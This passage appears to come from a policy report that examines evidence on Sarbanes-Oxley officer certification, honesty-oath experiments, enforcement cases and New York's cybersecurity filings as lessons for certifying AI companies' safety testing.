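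An older banking rule provides similar evidence. In 1992, well before Enron's collapse could have influenced anyone, American regulators began to require banks to report on their internal controls. Altamuro and Beatty found that the amounts banks set aside for bad loans then predicted their actual losses better. Companies that repaired weak controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also reported more reliable profits afterward, and often hired better-qualified finance chiefs.

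### What better auditing contributed

After the Act, 607 of 1,233 small audit firms with public clients left the market, according to a study by DeFond and Lennox that Coates and Srinivasan review. The firms that left had done worse work than those that stayed, and their clients moved to auditors who were more willing to warn that a company might not survive another year. DeFond and Lennox attribute the departures to the threat of PCAOB inspection. A chief executive's signature probably would not drive a bad auditor out of business, so this improvement should be credited to the Act's audit reforms rather than to certification.

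Dyck, Morse and Zingales calculated that auditors also uncovered a larger share of the corporate frauds in their data after the Act, 24 percent compared with 6 percent before it. The SEC's share rose from 5 to 10 percent. Certification may have helped a little, because a finance chief who has to certify that she told the auditor about certain frauds has more reason to disclose them. But auditors had several new reasons to look harder, and nobody has measured how many of these frauds they learned of from executives.

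Companies seem to value the audit of their controls, with reservations. In a 2013 survey by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, 80 percent of companies said the audit had improved their controls, and 53 percent said it had improved their financial reporting. Only 46 percent thought it helped them prevent and detect fraud. The response rate was 25 percent, and executives who had spent heavily on controls might be reluctant to say the money was wasted.

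The 2008 financial crisis was a hard test for all three safeguards. The investment bank Bear Stearns received a clean audit report on January 28 and failed on March 14. Lehman Brothers used short-term deals around the end of its reporting periods to make itself look smaller and less indebted. A bankruptcy court examiner concluded that Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had known about the deals and not questioned them. The Act required the chief executives and finance chiefs of both banks to certify the banks' reports.

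A bank can fail with accurate accounts, so the collapses don't prove that anyone certified something false. But Desai, Rajgopal and Yu found, in a large sample of banks, that auditors had shown no ability to foresee which ones were weak, while short sellers had. A few other studies are more favorable to auditors. One found that small and medium-sized American banks were less likely to fail if their auditors specialized in banking.

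### Did reports of weak controls give any warning?

Section 404 is supposed to reveal weak controls before they lead to false accounts. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) tested this on companies that had restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had reported a weakness while their accounts were wrong, and the proportion declined over time. Companies that needed to raise money from outside were less likely to report one.

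According to Global Compliance News' *study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015), a follow-up study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined 659 companies that filed restatements between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 of them, or 20 percent, had reported a material weakness in their internal controls before announcing the restatement.

The reports had some value. Under section 404, auditors gave adverse opinions on controls to 16.9 percent of companies in 2005 and 2.4 percent in 2010. The 20 percent figure for restating companies is higher than either, though the numbers aren't strictly comparable because a restating company may have had several years to report a weakness. Coates and Srinivasan cite several studies in which companies that reported weaknesses later had more restatements and more trouble with the SEC. A report of weak controls therefore gave investors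 good reason to worry, but a clean report was much weaker evidence that a company's accounts were reliable.

Companies have a motive to keep quiet about weak controls. The Act requires companies to disclose these weaknesses but doesn't forbid them, and it relies on investors to react. Investors do react, and a company that reports a weakness tends to pay more to borrow and to raise capital. Reporting one can also make it harder for executives to plead ignorance after a restatement. According to the American Accounting Association, penalties were more likely for restating companies that had reported a weakness than for those that hadn't.

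The fall in adverse opinions from 16.9 to 2.4 percent is hard to interpret. Companies may have fixed their controls, as Congress intended. Auditors may have become less strict after the PCAOB relaxed its rules in 2007. Or managers may have become better at persuading an auditor that a problem was only a significant deficiency. Rice and Weber found that a shrinking share of the restating companies had admitted their control weaknesses, which suggests that better controls are not the whole explanation.

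These officers' failure to report weaknesses may be the part of the record most relevant to AI. They failed to do so even though they had a recognized control framework and, at most companies under section 404, an auditor examining the same controls. A frontier developer's officers would have a similar motive not to report weaknesses, with less guidance and outside scrutiny.

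## Does signing a statement make people more honest or more careful?

Sarah Teslik told the Senate that executives would think twice before signing, as taxpayers do. She could have meant that an executive who knows a figure is wrong would be less willing to report it if required to sign for it, or that an executive who doesn't know whether the figure is right would take more trouble to find out. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether signatures and oaths make people more honest, but the evidence that certification makes executives more careful comes mostly from interviews and surveys.

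### Signing at the top of the form

In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in rather than afterward. They thought signing first would remind people of their morals before they had a chance to cheat.

In their first experiment, 101 students solved puzzles for money and then reported their earnings and travel costs on a mock tax form. The researchers paid the students whatever they claimed but knew, without telling them, how many puzzles each had solved. A third of the students signed a declaration at the top of the form, a third signed it at the bottom, and a third didn't sign. The declaration resembled an officer's certificate because it stated that the return was correct "to the best of my knowledge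 and belief". Fewer students cheated when they signed at the top, and a second experiment with 60 students found similar results. In the third experiment, a car insurer asked 13,488 customers for their odometer readings. Those who signed before giving their readings reported driving 10.3 percent more miles. The researchers took this as a sign of honesty because drivers have a reason to understate their mileage to an insurer.

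Governments in several countries tried to use the finding. One local government spent six months and $15,000 of staff time moving a signature box, according to *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). All five of the original researchers co-wrote the paper, which reports six new experiments in which 5,794 participants rolled dice, unscrambled words or solved puzzles for money. Signing first did not significantly reduce cheating in any of them. One of the six directly repeated the original study's first experiment, using 1,235 people, enough to detect an effect on the share of people who cheated that was a seventh as large as the original.

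The researchers also posted the insurance data online, and in 2021 Data Colada, a blog about research methods, showed that someone had fabricated them. Roughly equal numbers of cars had supposedly covered 500, 10,000 and 40,000 miles between the two readings, and none had covered more than 50,000. Real customers often round their mileage, but the later readings showed no sign of rounding. Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in a different font and seemed to be copies of the other half with a small random number added. The file doesn't show who fabricated the data. The journal retracted the paper, and Mazar has published a statement about the retraction on Many Co-Authors' *Living #100*.

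This failure is only weak evidence against certification, because nearly everyone in the new experiments signed and only the position of the signature varied. An officer signs after her staff have prepared the figures, so the most relevant comparison is between signing at the bottom and not signing at all. Kristal and colleagues mention two experiments that made this comparison, one of them from the 2012 paper. Neither found a difference, but they say they have too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

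*Collective Honesty?* reports a more encouraging result. Only 2 of 20 people who signed at the top exaggerated their scores, compared with 9 of 23 who didn't sign. But if one more signer had cheated, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The 2012 laboratory experiments also had small groups and large effects.

### Which oaths work?

Experiments on oaths usually compare people who promise to be honest with people who promise nothing. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. ("Ex ante" means that people took the oath before they had a chance to lie.) Participants earned money by sorting numbers, reported their own income, and paid 35 percent tax on whatever they reported. Nothing happened to those who lied. A quarter of participants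 reported less than they had earned, and almost a third of those claimed to have earned nothing, according to Young (2025), in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*

The wording of the oath made a large difference. Ten of the oaths worked, raising the share of income that people reported by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The average gain across all the oaths was 3.9 points, according to IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025). With the best oath, a group that had earned $1,000 would declare about $85 more of it and pay about $30 more in tax.

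| What the oath or its introduction emphasized | Result |
|---|---|
| Honestly reporting the final income from the sorting task | Most effective, 8.5 points |
| Misreporting income is forbidden | Second most effective |
| "Either the reporting is honest or it is not" | Effective |
| Lying would leave less money for the Red Cross | Effective |
| How most other participants behave | Moderately effective |
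| "I am an honest person" | No effect |
| "Honesty fosters trust in society" | No effect |
| The guilt that a liar would feel | No effect |

The researchers think that a specific oath makes it harder for people to justify a lie to themselves. Someone who has promised to be an honest person can decide that keeping a few dollars doesn't make them dishonest, but someone who has promised to report this particular income honestly can't use that excuse. Parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate are this specific, such as the statement that the officer has told the auditors about any fraud by managers. The certificate's phrase "fairly presents" leaves more room for excuses. For an AI company, a statement that it ran every test in its framework would be closer to the best oath in the table, while a promise to develop AI responsibly would resemble the ones that failed.

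Other experiments have found smaller or less certain effects. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found an average effect of 0.13 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person who had taken the oath would be more honest than one who hadn't about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In one of its studies the oath made people less honest, perhaps because they resented it. According to the paper, earlier researchers often found no effect, especially outside the laboratory.

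*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* studied people more likely to become executives. They played a game in which they could send another player a true or a false message. Some were first offered an oath to sign, promising to tell the truth. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56 percent to 41 percent with the oath, though a drop that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time if the oath did nothing. The oath more than halved the share of lies that benefited the sender at the other player's expense, but did much less to prevent lies that benefited both players. This is a little worrying for certification, because an executive who hides a bad quarter or a failed safety test can easily persuade herself that she is protecting her employees and shareholders too.

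### What auditors and directors noticed

None of these experiments tested whether signing makes people more careful, because the participants already knew the truth or could easily work it out. A better test would be to tell a random half of a company's factory managers that they will have to sign their safety records, then count the inspections each manager carries out. Researchers have instead asked people who work with executives what they noticed after 2002.

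For *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010), Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed 30 managers and partners at three of the four largest accounting firms in 2006. They had done a similar study in 1999 and 2000, before Enron collapsed. The auditors said that certification had improved the integrity of financial reporting and that audit committees had become much more active, meeting more than six times a year on average instead of two or three.

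But the auditors doubted that executives had given up much power. The Act makes the audit committee responsible for hiring the auditor, yet many of those interviewed said management still drove the decision. About half said discussions with the committee didn't help settle disputes with management. The researchers warn that some of the changes may have been "more form than substance".

Cohen, Hayes and colleagues (2013) interviewed 22 experienced directors of American companies for *The effectiveness of SOX regulation*. The directors thought certification had brought "heightened ownership and diligence" to everyone who made decisions about the accounts, not only to the chief executive. This is the most direct evidence that certification makes people more careful, and it fits the theory that a chief executive who has to sign will put pressure on the people below her.

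The directors also blamed certification for some of the Act's drawbacks. They said that auditors and audit committees, to protect themselves against lawsuits, had become more formalistic in choosing accounting policies, and that boards focused too much on reporting risks and too little on strategy. So some of the new diligence may have been collecting signatures as a defense against lawsuits, which an outside director could easily mistake for a search for errors.

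These interviews covered only 52 people, describing other people's conduct from memory. Like the researchers who studied company accounts, they couldn't easily separate the effects of certification from those of the new audit rules. The auditors also had a commercial reason to like the Act, because it had brought them a lot of work. Directors as a group may have been less enthusiastic than the 22 interviewed. In an earlier survey of directors, reported by HispanicAd before section 404 took effect, only 44 percent thought certification would make a difference, compared with 50 percent for the reports on internal controls.

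Some executives signed without checking anything. Cooley's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* quotes a complaint alleging that the chief executive of a company called CKP certified a filing without reading it because a director had assured him it was accurate. According to the complaint, the filing contained the same errors that the auditors had warned him about earlier that day.

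Engebretson and Meier surveyed 308 people in five professions that prepare, check or use company accounts (*The Perceived Effectiveness of the Officer Certification Requirement under Sarbanes-Oxley*, 2011). The table gives their average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree).

| Statement | Bankers | Financial analysts | Public accountants | Accounting educators | Internal auditors |
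|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification makes companies better at identifying risks and more aware of controls | 2.96 | 2.53 | 2.91 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| It ensures that reports contain no material errors or omissions | 3.70 | 3.55 | 3.95 | 3.90 | 3.51 |
| Its costs outweigh its benefits | 2.34 | 3.04 | 3.31 | 3.50 | 3.44 |
| Officers can't know that distant operations are free of wrongdoing | 2.31 | 2.48 | 2.50 | 2.56 | 2.84 |
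| Officers will try to shield their personal assets | 1.86 | 1.89 | 2.25 | 2.43 | 2.20 |

Internal auditors agreed most strongly that certification made companies more careful. They are well placed to know because they test companies' controls from the inside, although the Act also gave them more influence. Bankers, who rely on the accounts to make loans, were close to neutral and were the only group to think the costs outweighed the benefits. All five groups doubted that certification could guarantee accurate accounts, but that is a very high standard. The groups agreed most strongly that executives would try to protect their own assets, which suggests they expected executives to take the threat of liability seriously.

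### Signing eight certificates a year

A chief executive signs the same two certificates 20 times each over five years, whereas people in the experiments typically took an oath once. Zickfeld and colleagues found that two of their oaths, including the most effective one, worked better when participants had to retype them instead of ticking a box. Presumably retyping made people think about what they were promising. A chief executive signing the same page for the twentieth time probably thinks about it much less.

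There is little direct evidence on whether officers' care fades with repetition. Espahbodi and colleagues found that aggressive accounting adjustments returned, which may be a sign that it does. However, the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes recent interviews with 21 audit partners, who still considered audit committees more diligent than in earlier eras. Committee members don't sign the certificates, so this shows only that some of the Act's effects have lasted. Procedures may also outlast the signer's concern. A company that sends its managers a questionnaire every quarter will keep receiving answers even if the chief executive has stopped worrying about her signature.

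Executives also face much higher stakes than participants in the experiments did. Participants in the experiments by Kristal and colleagues could gain at most about $50 by cheating, whereas the chief executive of the machine company in the earlier example had a $2 million bonus to lose. A promise that keeps someone from cheating for $5 may not keep an executive honest when $2 million is at stake. But she could also go to prison for a false certificate, while participants in the tax game risked nothing by lying. If fear of prosecution makes her tell the truth, that is a good reason to have a penalty, but it isn't evidence that signing itself makes people honest.

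The biggest difference between the tax game and executive certification is how much the signer knows. Participants in the game could report their income accurately without asking anyone. A chief executive usually can't do that for a large company's accounts, and an oath can't make her disclose an error she has never heard of. The oath experiments apply better to the people below her. The controller who finds that six acceptance forms are missing is in much the same position as a participant in the game, because she knows the truth and has to answer a specific question about it.

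The leader of an AI company's biological testing team knows which version of the model the team tested. The experiments give some reason to expect a more honest answer if the chief executive asks for a signed note naming that version than if she asks whether the team takes safety seriously. The directors' interviews suggest that she would be more likely to ask if she had to sign a certificate herself, though nobody has tested this in an experiment.

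## Are officers punished for false certifications?

Federal prosecutors and the SEC rarely punish an officer for a false certificate alone. They nearly always attach the certification charge to a larger accusation of fraud, and the charge tends to succeed or fail with that accusation. An executive who signs a false certificate has more reason to fear losing her job or her bonus than going to prison for signing it.

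### Charges under section 906

There seems to be no official count of prosecutions under section 906, the Act's criminal provision on certificates. The closest published figures are for securities fraud under section 1348 of the criminal code, a broader offense also created by the Act. TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 1348* lists 25 prosecutions and 11 convictions in the first nine months of fiscal year 2026. Prosecutors probably use section 906 less often, because it applies to only two officers in each company. Madigan reported in *SOX* in 2006 that just a handful of cases under the Act had reached court in four years, and asked whether prosecutors needed the Act at all.

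Officers often aren't punished for false certifications. Section 906 requires a prosecutor to prove that an officer knew a report was false. A prosecutor who can prove that can usually prove fraud too, and the fraud laws also cover people who signed nothing. Timothy Hoeffner, a lawyer who represents companies and their officers, called false certification "just another variation on the basic charge" of fraud in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*.

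Prosecutors do sometimes win convictions for false certification when they charge it alongside other fraud offenses. In 2017 a federal jury in New York convicted Brian Block, a former finance chief of the property company American Realty Capital Properties, on two counts of false certification, as well as conspiracy, securities fraud and making false filings. The judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, far below the 20-year maximum for a willfully false certificate.

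### HealthSouth and the finance chiefs who confessed

Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Birmingham, Alabama, had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion since the 1990s. Each quarter, senior finance staff compared the real results with what Wall Street expected and filled the gap with invented entries, many of them too small for the auditors to check.

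All five people who had served as HealthSouth's chief financial officer pleaded guilty. Two of them, Weston Smith and William Owens, pleaded guilty in March 2003 to charges that included false certification. HealthSouth said in its June 2005 annual report, quoted in the University of Wollongong's account of the case, that at least 17 former officers had agreed to plead guilty to various crimes.

According to the same account, the full fraud came to light because Smith realized it was about to be discovered, thought of the penalties in the new Act, and went to the authorities. This is some of the best evidence that criminal penalties for false certification can work. But Smith had already signed a false certificate, so the threat did not stop him from lying, though it may have helped persuade him to confess a few months later, when he expected to be caught anyway.

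A grand jury indicted Scrushy that October. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy* lists charges of false certification and attempted false certification alongside conspiracy, money laundering, and mail, wire and securities fraud. Only three of the original 85 counts came under section 906, partly because much of the alleged fraud predated the Act. Scrushy's lawyers argued that section 906 was too vague to enforce, but the judge let the charges stand.

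Scrushy went on trial in January 2005 on a revised indictment of 58 counts, and 36 remained when the jury began deliberating. All five former finance chiefs testified against him, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*, and prosecutors played secret recordings of his conversations. His lawyers answered that his subordinates had run the fraud to raise the share price and get rich, then blamed him to save themselves. According to American Medical News (2005), the defense portrayed him as an "unwitting scapegoat".

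In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted Scrushy on every count. The case against him had looked like one of the strongest of its kind, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. Reeves's *Scrushy acquitted on all counts in HealthSouth fraud* notes that he was the first high-profile chief executive to escape conviction in the wave of prosecutions after Enron.

The certificate established that Scrushy had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove that he knew they were false. They relied heavily on witnesses who had admitted to fraud themselves and hoped for lighter sentences. Three months earlier, another jury had convicted WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, without a false certification charge, after his finance chief testified against him. A single acquittal by a jury in Scrushy's home city, where he was a prominent donor, can't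 settle how useful certificates are. But the two verdicts suggest that jurors' trust in the insiders mattered more than the certificate.

The HealthSouth case illustrates another weakness of section 906. Only the section 302 certificate covers the procedures that should alert an officer to problems, so jurors who believed that Scrushy's staff had deceived him had no reason to convict him for failing to set up procedures that would have exposed the deception.

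Scrushy fared much worse in civil court, where a plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. In one shareholder lawsuit, a court ordered him to repay $47.8 million in bonuses, according to LittleSis' *Richard M Scrushy*. In 2009 an Alabama judge found that he had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion. He went to prison for bribery in an unrelated case.

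### Is a false certificate a violation in itself?

The SEC can't imprison anyone, but it can sue officers for money and ask a court to bar them from running public companies. Cedric Kushner Promotions (CKP), the boxing promoter mentioned earlier, was one of its early targets. The company's chief executive had allegedly signed without reading the filing. Ken Winer, a lawyer quoted in *SEC Brings Another Certification Enforcement* (2004), thought the alleged conduct was so egregious that the SEC would probably have sued even without the certificate.

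For several years, some judges doubted that the SEC could sue over a false certificate. Defense lawyers argued that the SEC's rule required officers only to file a certificate, so even a false one satisfied it. The argument succeeded for Angelo Mozilo, the former chief executive of the mortgage lender Countrywide, and his finance chief. Naked Capitalism's *More on the Lack of Criminal Prosecutions* (2011) quotes the court's order, which held that a false certification was not an independent violation, and presents the ruling as a "missed smoking gun" in explaining why so few executives faced prosecution after the financial crisis. The ruling may explain some of the SEC's caution, but it concerned the SEC's civil rule and left prosecutors free to use section 906.

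The federal appeals court for California and other western states rejected that reading in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), ruling that a duty to certify includes a duty to certify truthfully. The SEC can therefore sue an officer who signs a false certificate as well as one who signs none. In that case, the SEC had accused Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve, the former chief executive and finance chief of the water treatment company Basin Water, of inflating its revenue. The SEC's *Court Finds Defendants Not Liable in Financial Fraud Case* (2014) reports that a judge found them not liable on any claim after a two-week trial without a jury. The appeals court threw out that judgment because the SEC had been entitled to a jury.

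In its other important ruling, the court rejected Jensen and Tekulve's argument that section 304, the rule on returning pay after a restatement caused by misconduct, applied only if the misconduct was their own. The SEC had held the court's view since 2009, when it sued Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, without accusing him of any part in the company's fraud. Jenkins settled in 2011 and returned $2.8 million.

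Jensen and Tekulve never had their jury trial. They settled in September 2017 without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations.

| | Jensen, chief executive | Tekulve, finance chief |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| Pay returned under section 304 | $1,551,077 | $1,200 |
| Ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company | Three years | One year |

*Final Judgment as to Defendant Peter L. Jensen* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2017) required Jensen to return pay worth almost twelve times his penalty. The same court's judgment against Tekulve, in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Peter L Jensen et al* (2017), imposed the same penalty but required him to return almost no pay. Section 304 covers only bonuses and gains from shares, so an officer who received little of either has little to return, however much he was to blame.

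### How often the SEC uses its power

The SEC made little use of its victory. From 2020 to 2024 it brought fewer than two dozen cases against chief executives and chief financial officers for false certification, according to *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), a summary of research by Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024, it brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds. Even if all the certification cases had fallen in those two years, they would have made up less than 2 percent of the total.

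Most of the officers worked for very small listed companies, and the SEC usually added the certification claim to a fraud case. In *Unflexed Muscle*, Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) found only one case in more than 20 years that rested on a knowingly false certificate alone. They found none that rested on a careless one, although they read the rule as covering negligence. They call enforcement against officers of the large companies in the S&P 500 "nearly nonexistent".

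They think the SEC chose this deliberately and was wrong to do so. A separate certification case may add little against officers who took part in a fraud, because a fraud case already offers the same remedies. But the SEC can't easily reach officers who signed carelessly in any other way. There are few certification cases even though false accounts are not rare. In the published version of their study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud each year, lower than their earlier figure of 15 percent. The SEC brought fewer than five certification cases a year against officers of companies of any size. Not every fraud makes a certificate false, but the gap is still very large.

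Boards of directors punish chief executives more often than the SEC does. *How Sarbanes-Oxley Changed Firms' Responses to Announcements of Earnings Restatements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) found that companies came under more pressure to replace their chief executives after a restatement once the Act had made those executives responsible for the accounts. No law requires companies to replace them, but doing so is a costly and visible way to show investors that something will change, and companies also do it because of press coverage. Losing the job may be the Act's most reliable penalty, though it can fall as easily on an honest executive whose staff deceived her as on one who lied.

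### Companies that admitted weak controls fared worse

A law that relies on officers to report their companies' weaknesses should treat them better when they do than when they don't. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, tested whether Sarbanes-Oxley does this, using the 659 restating companies described earlier. Of the 525 that had given no warning, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak all along.

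The researchers found no sign that companies that gave no warning, or their executives, suffered for it. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* reports that companies that had given a warning did worse.

| What happened after the restatement | How much more likely if the company had reported weak controls beforehand |
|---|---|
| The SEC took action | About 6 percent |
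| Shareholders filed a class action | 5 to 10 percent |
| The company replaced its chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15 to 26 percent |
| The company changed its auditor | 6 to 9 percent |

The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the size of the misstatement, how long it lasted and how the share price reacted, so it does not seem to be simply that the companies that gave a warning had bigger problems. It also held among companies that seemed to have misstated their accounts on purpose. The researchers argue that a reported weakness undermines an executive's later plea of ignorance, which makes the executive an easier target for the SEC.

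The figures on executives can be read more charitably, since a board may reasonably dismiss a finance chief who announced a weakness in March and still hadn't fixed it when the accounts had to be corrected a year later. The study also can't show what happened to companies that reported a weakness, repaired it and never had to restate, and honesty may have helped them. Still, on this evidence, an executive who knows about a weakness and fears a restatement gains nothing by reporting it first. Certification was meant to stop executives from pleading ignorance, but in these cases those who had reported no weakness were better placed to do so.

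### When does a false signature pay?

Economists often compare the gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. Suppose the chief executive of the machine company knows that the annual report still includes the $12 million of premature sales. If she signs, she keeps her $2 million bonus, and if she insists on a correction, she loses it.

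Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the error is ever discovered. The other figures in the table are also invented, but they reflect how rarely officers face legal penalties. Each expected cost is the loss multiplied by the chance in the second column and then by 20 percent.

| Consequence | Chance if the error comes to light | Loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| She returns the bonus | 100 percent | $2 million | $400,000 |
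| She loses her job | 50 percent | $6 million in future pay | $600,000 |
| The SEC sues her | 10 percent | $1 million in penalties and legal fees | $20,000 |
| She goes to prison | 1 percent | $50 million, the most she would pay to avoid it | $100,000 |
| Total | | | $1,120,000 |

Signing gains her $2 million at an expected cost of $1.12 million, so a purely calculating executive would sign. Legal penalties account for only $120,000 of that cost. If the prison sentence were doubled and she dreaded it twice as much, the expected cost would rise by $100,000 and she would still sign. Raising the chance of prison after discovery from 1 to 10 percent would bring the total to $2.02 million, just enough to deter her. Raising the chance of discovery from 20 to 36 percent would also deter her, since every cost in the table depends on it. In this example, a better auditor or a controller more willing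 to report fraud would deter her more than the long prison sentences in section 906.

She might also lose money on her shares. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* examined 585 enforcement cases and found that companies lost an average of 38 percent of their market value when their misconduct became public. About a quarter of that loss came from investors correcting an inflated price, which an honest report would have caused anyway. If she owns $10 million of the company's shares, discovery would cost her roughly another $2.9 million, which adds about $570,000 to the expected cost. The total is still less than her bonus, and 38 percent is probably too high for an error this small.

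Real executives don't calculate like this. Many would refuse to sign because the report was false, and for others even a 1 percent chance of prison would outweigh everything else. But the example shows roughly where certification is weak. At a frontier developer, the gain from an on-time release could be far larger than a $2 million bonus, and the chance that an outsider discovers a skipped test may well be lower than 20 percent.

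### How sub-certifications protect the signer

If the chief executive never hears about the six machines, Section 906 doesn't apply to her, because she doesn't know that the report is false. Whether she hears about them depends largely on the sub-certifications, which executives have two different reasons to collect.

They can inform the chief executive, as the controller's list of six exceptions would. Once she reads that list, she has to either correct the accounts or knowingly sign a false report, and a prosecutor could later show the list to a jury.

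Written assurances from division heads can also protect the certifying officer. If every division head signs without exceptions and the accounts turn out to be false, her lawyer can show the jury the assurances and argue that she asked the right people and they lied. Scrushy's defense relied on a similar argument, and signed assurances from his finance staff would have strengthened it. They would have helped him whether he was the victim of the fraud or its leader, because the documents would have looked the same in both cases.

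An executive who mainly wants protection will therefore ask division heads for a vague statement, such as "I am not aware of any material errors," which they can honestly sign without checking anything. She can also have the finance staff resolve every exception before the file reaches her, so that she sees only clean signatures. Either way, she can show that she asked, and she is unlikely to learn of any errors.

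The law limits this tactic. Federal judges can tell jurors to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as the judges did in the trials of Ebbers and Enron's Jeffrey Skilling. In the Cedric Kushner Promotions case, the SEC did not accept one director's assurance as an excuse. Sub-certifications are no defense under section 304, because after *Jensen* an officer may have to return her bonus even if she did nothing wrong. That gives her a financial reason to ask questions that might turn up bad news.

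The AI company's chief executive has the same choice when she writes to her team leaders. She can ask which version of the model each team tested, or whether each team has met its obligations under the safety framework. She could use either set of signed replies in her defense, but only the answers to the first question would show that the biological tests were three weeks out of date.

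## How has officer certification worked outside financial reporting?

Some American regulators require officers to certify technical work, such as computer security, the handling of personal data and air pollution control. These certifications are closer to AI safety certification than financial ones are, because the officer vouches for engineering usually done by others. Researchers have studied them far less than Sarbanes-Oxley certifications.

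| Regime | Who signs | What the signer states | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's cybersecurity rule | The highest-ranking executive and the head of information security | The company materially complied last year, or where it fell short | Penalties on the company; general criminal law for the signer |
| The 2019 order against Facebook | Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers | The privacy program complies in all material respects | Civil and criminal penalties for the signer |
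| California's privacy regulations | The executive responsible for the risk assessments or the audit | The company did the work, and the information it submitted is true | Prosecution for perjury |
| Clean Air Act permits | A senior officer or plant manager | Whether the plant met each condition of its permit | Up to two years in prison |
| Aircraft makers (proposal only) | The chief executive | The aircraft and the company's safety controls are sound | Not specified, but modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley |

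### New York's cybersecurity filing

The New York Department of Financial Services, whose new office will also oversee frontier developers, enacted a cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other financial companies on March 1, 2017. The rule requires specific safeguards, such as multi-factor authentication for remote logins, and a yearly certification. In an early text of the rule, the department explained that senior management "must take this issue seriously" and be responsible for the company's program.

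At first, the chair of the board or a senior officer had to certify that the company complied with the entire rule. BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It* explains that a company could not certify if it had discovered any noncompliance during the year, even a minor problem that it had quickly fixed. A company that found one unprotected server in March and repaired it in April could either file a false certification the following year or file nothing, and both would break the rule.

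An amendment that took effect on November 1, 2023, according to ComplianceForge, gave companies a lawful way to admit noncompliance. By April 15 each year, a company must now file either a certification that it "materially" complied with the rule during the previous year or an acknowledgment that it did not. The acknowledgment must list every section that the company materially failed to meet, describe how far it fell short, and either give a timetable for fixing the failures or confirm that they have been fixed.

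New York's acknowledgment seems better designed than Sarbanes-Oxley's disclosure for getting companies to report bad news, because it goes to the regulator and the rule doesn't require the company to publish it. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a listed company must admit a material weakness to its investors and lenders. But New York's regulator can also impose penalties, so an executive worried about them may still prefer to decide that a fault was not material.

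The amendment also requires two signatures, from the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer. The security chief usually knows whether the safeguards work, and the chief executive can pay for better ones. SB 1047 would have required only one of these two kinds of signer. The second signature adds little in small companies. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, a guide for insurance agencies, notes that most of the association's members have no security chief, and that an owner who runs both the agency and its cybersecurity signs in both spaces. Every company must keep the documents that support its filing for five years.

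The department has penalized several companies that certified compliance when they had not complied.

| Company and date of settlement | Years wrongly certified | Main faults | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Securities, a broker, April 2021 | 2019 | Incomplete use of a second login check; unreported break-ins | $3 million |
| First Unum and Paul Revere, insurers, May 2021 | 2018 | Incomplete use of a second login check | $1.8 million |
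| Carnival, a cruise line licensed to sell insurance, June 2022 | 2018 to 2020 | No second login check for several years; late report of a break-in; poor staff training | $5 million |
| Robinhood Crypto, a trading company, August 2022 | 2019 | Weak programs against hacking and money laundering | $30 million |

The false certifications were fairly easy to prove because a second login check is either on or off. Each company's payment covered all of its violations, so the penalty for a false filing alone is unknown. The settlements imposed nothing on the officers who had signed. In all but the Robinhood case, the department learned of the faults after someone had broken into the company's systems or email. A company with the same faults but no break-in might have kept certifying compliance for years.

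In 2015 the department proposed a companion rule on money laundering, under which a senior officer who filed an "incorrect or false" certification could have faced criminal penalties. Banks objected that "incorrect" would cover honest mistakes, and the department dropped the threat from the final rule in 2016. Wiener made a similar change to SB 1047 in 2024.

### Mark Zuckerberg's quarterly certification

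In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) also required the company to run a detailed privacy program for 20 years. For example, the company must review the privacy risks of every new product before launch and assess the risks across its whole business every year.

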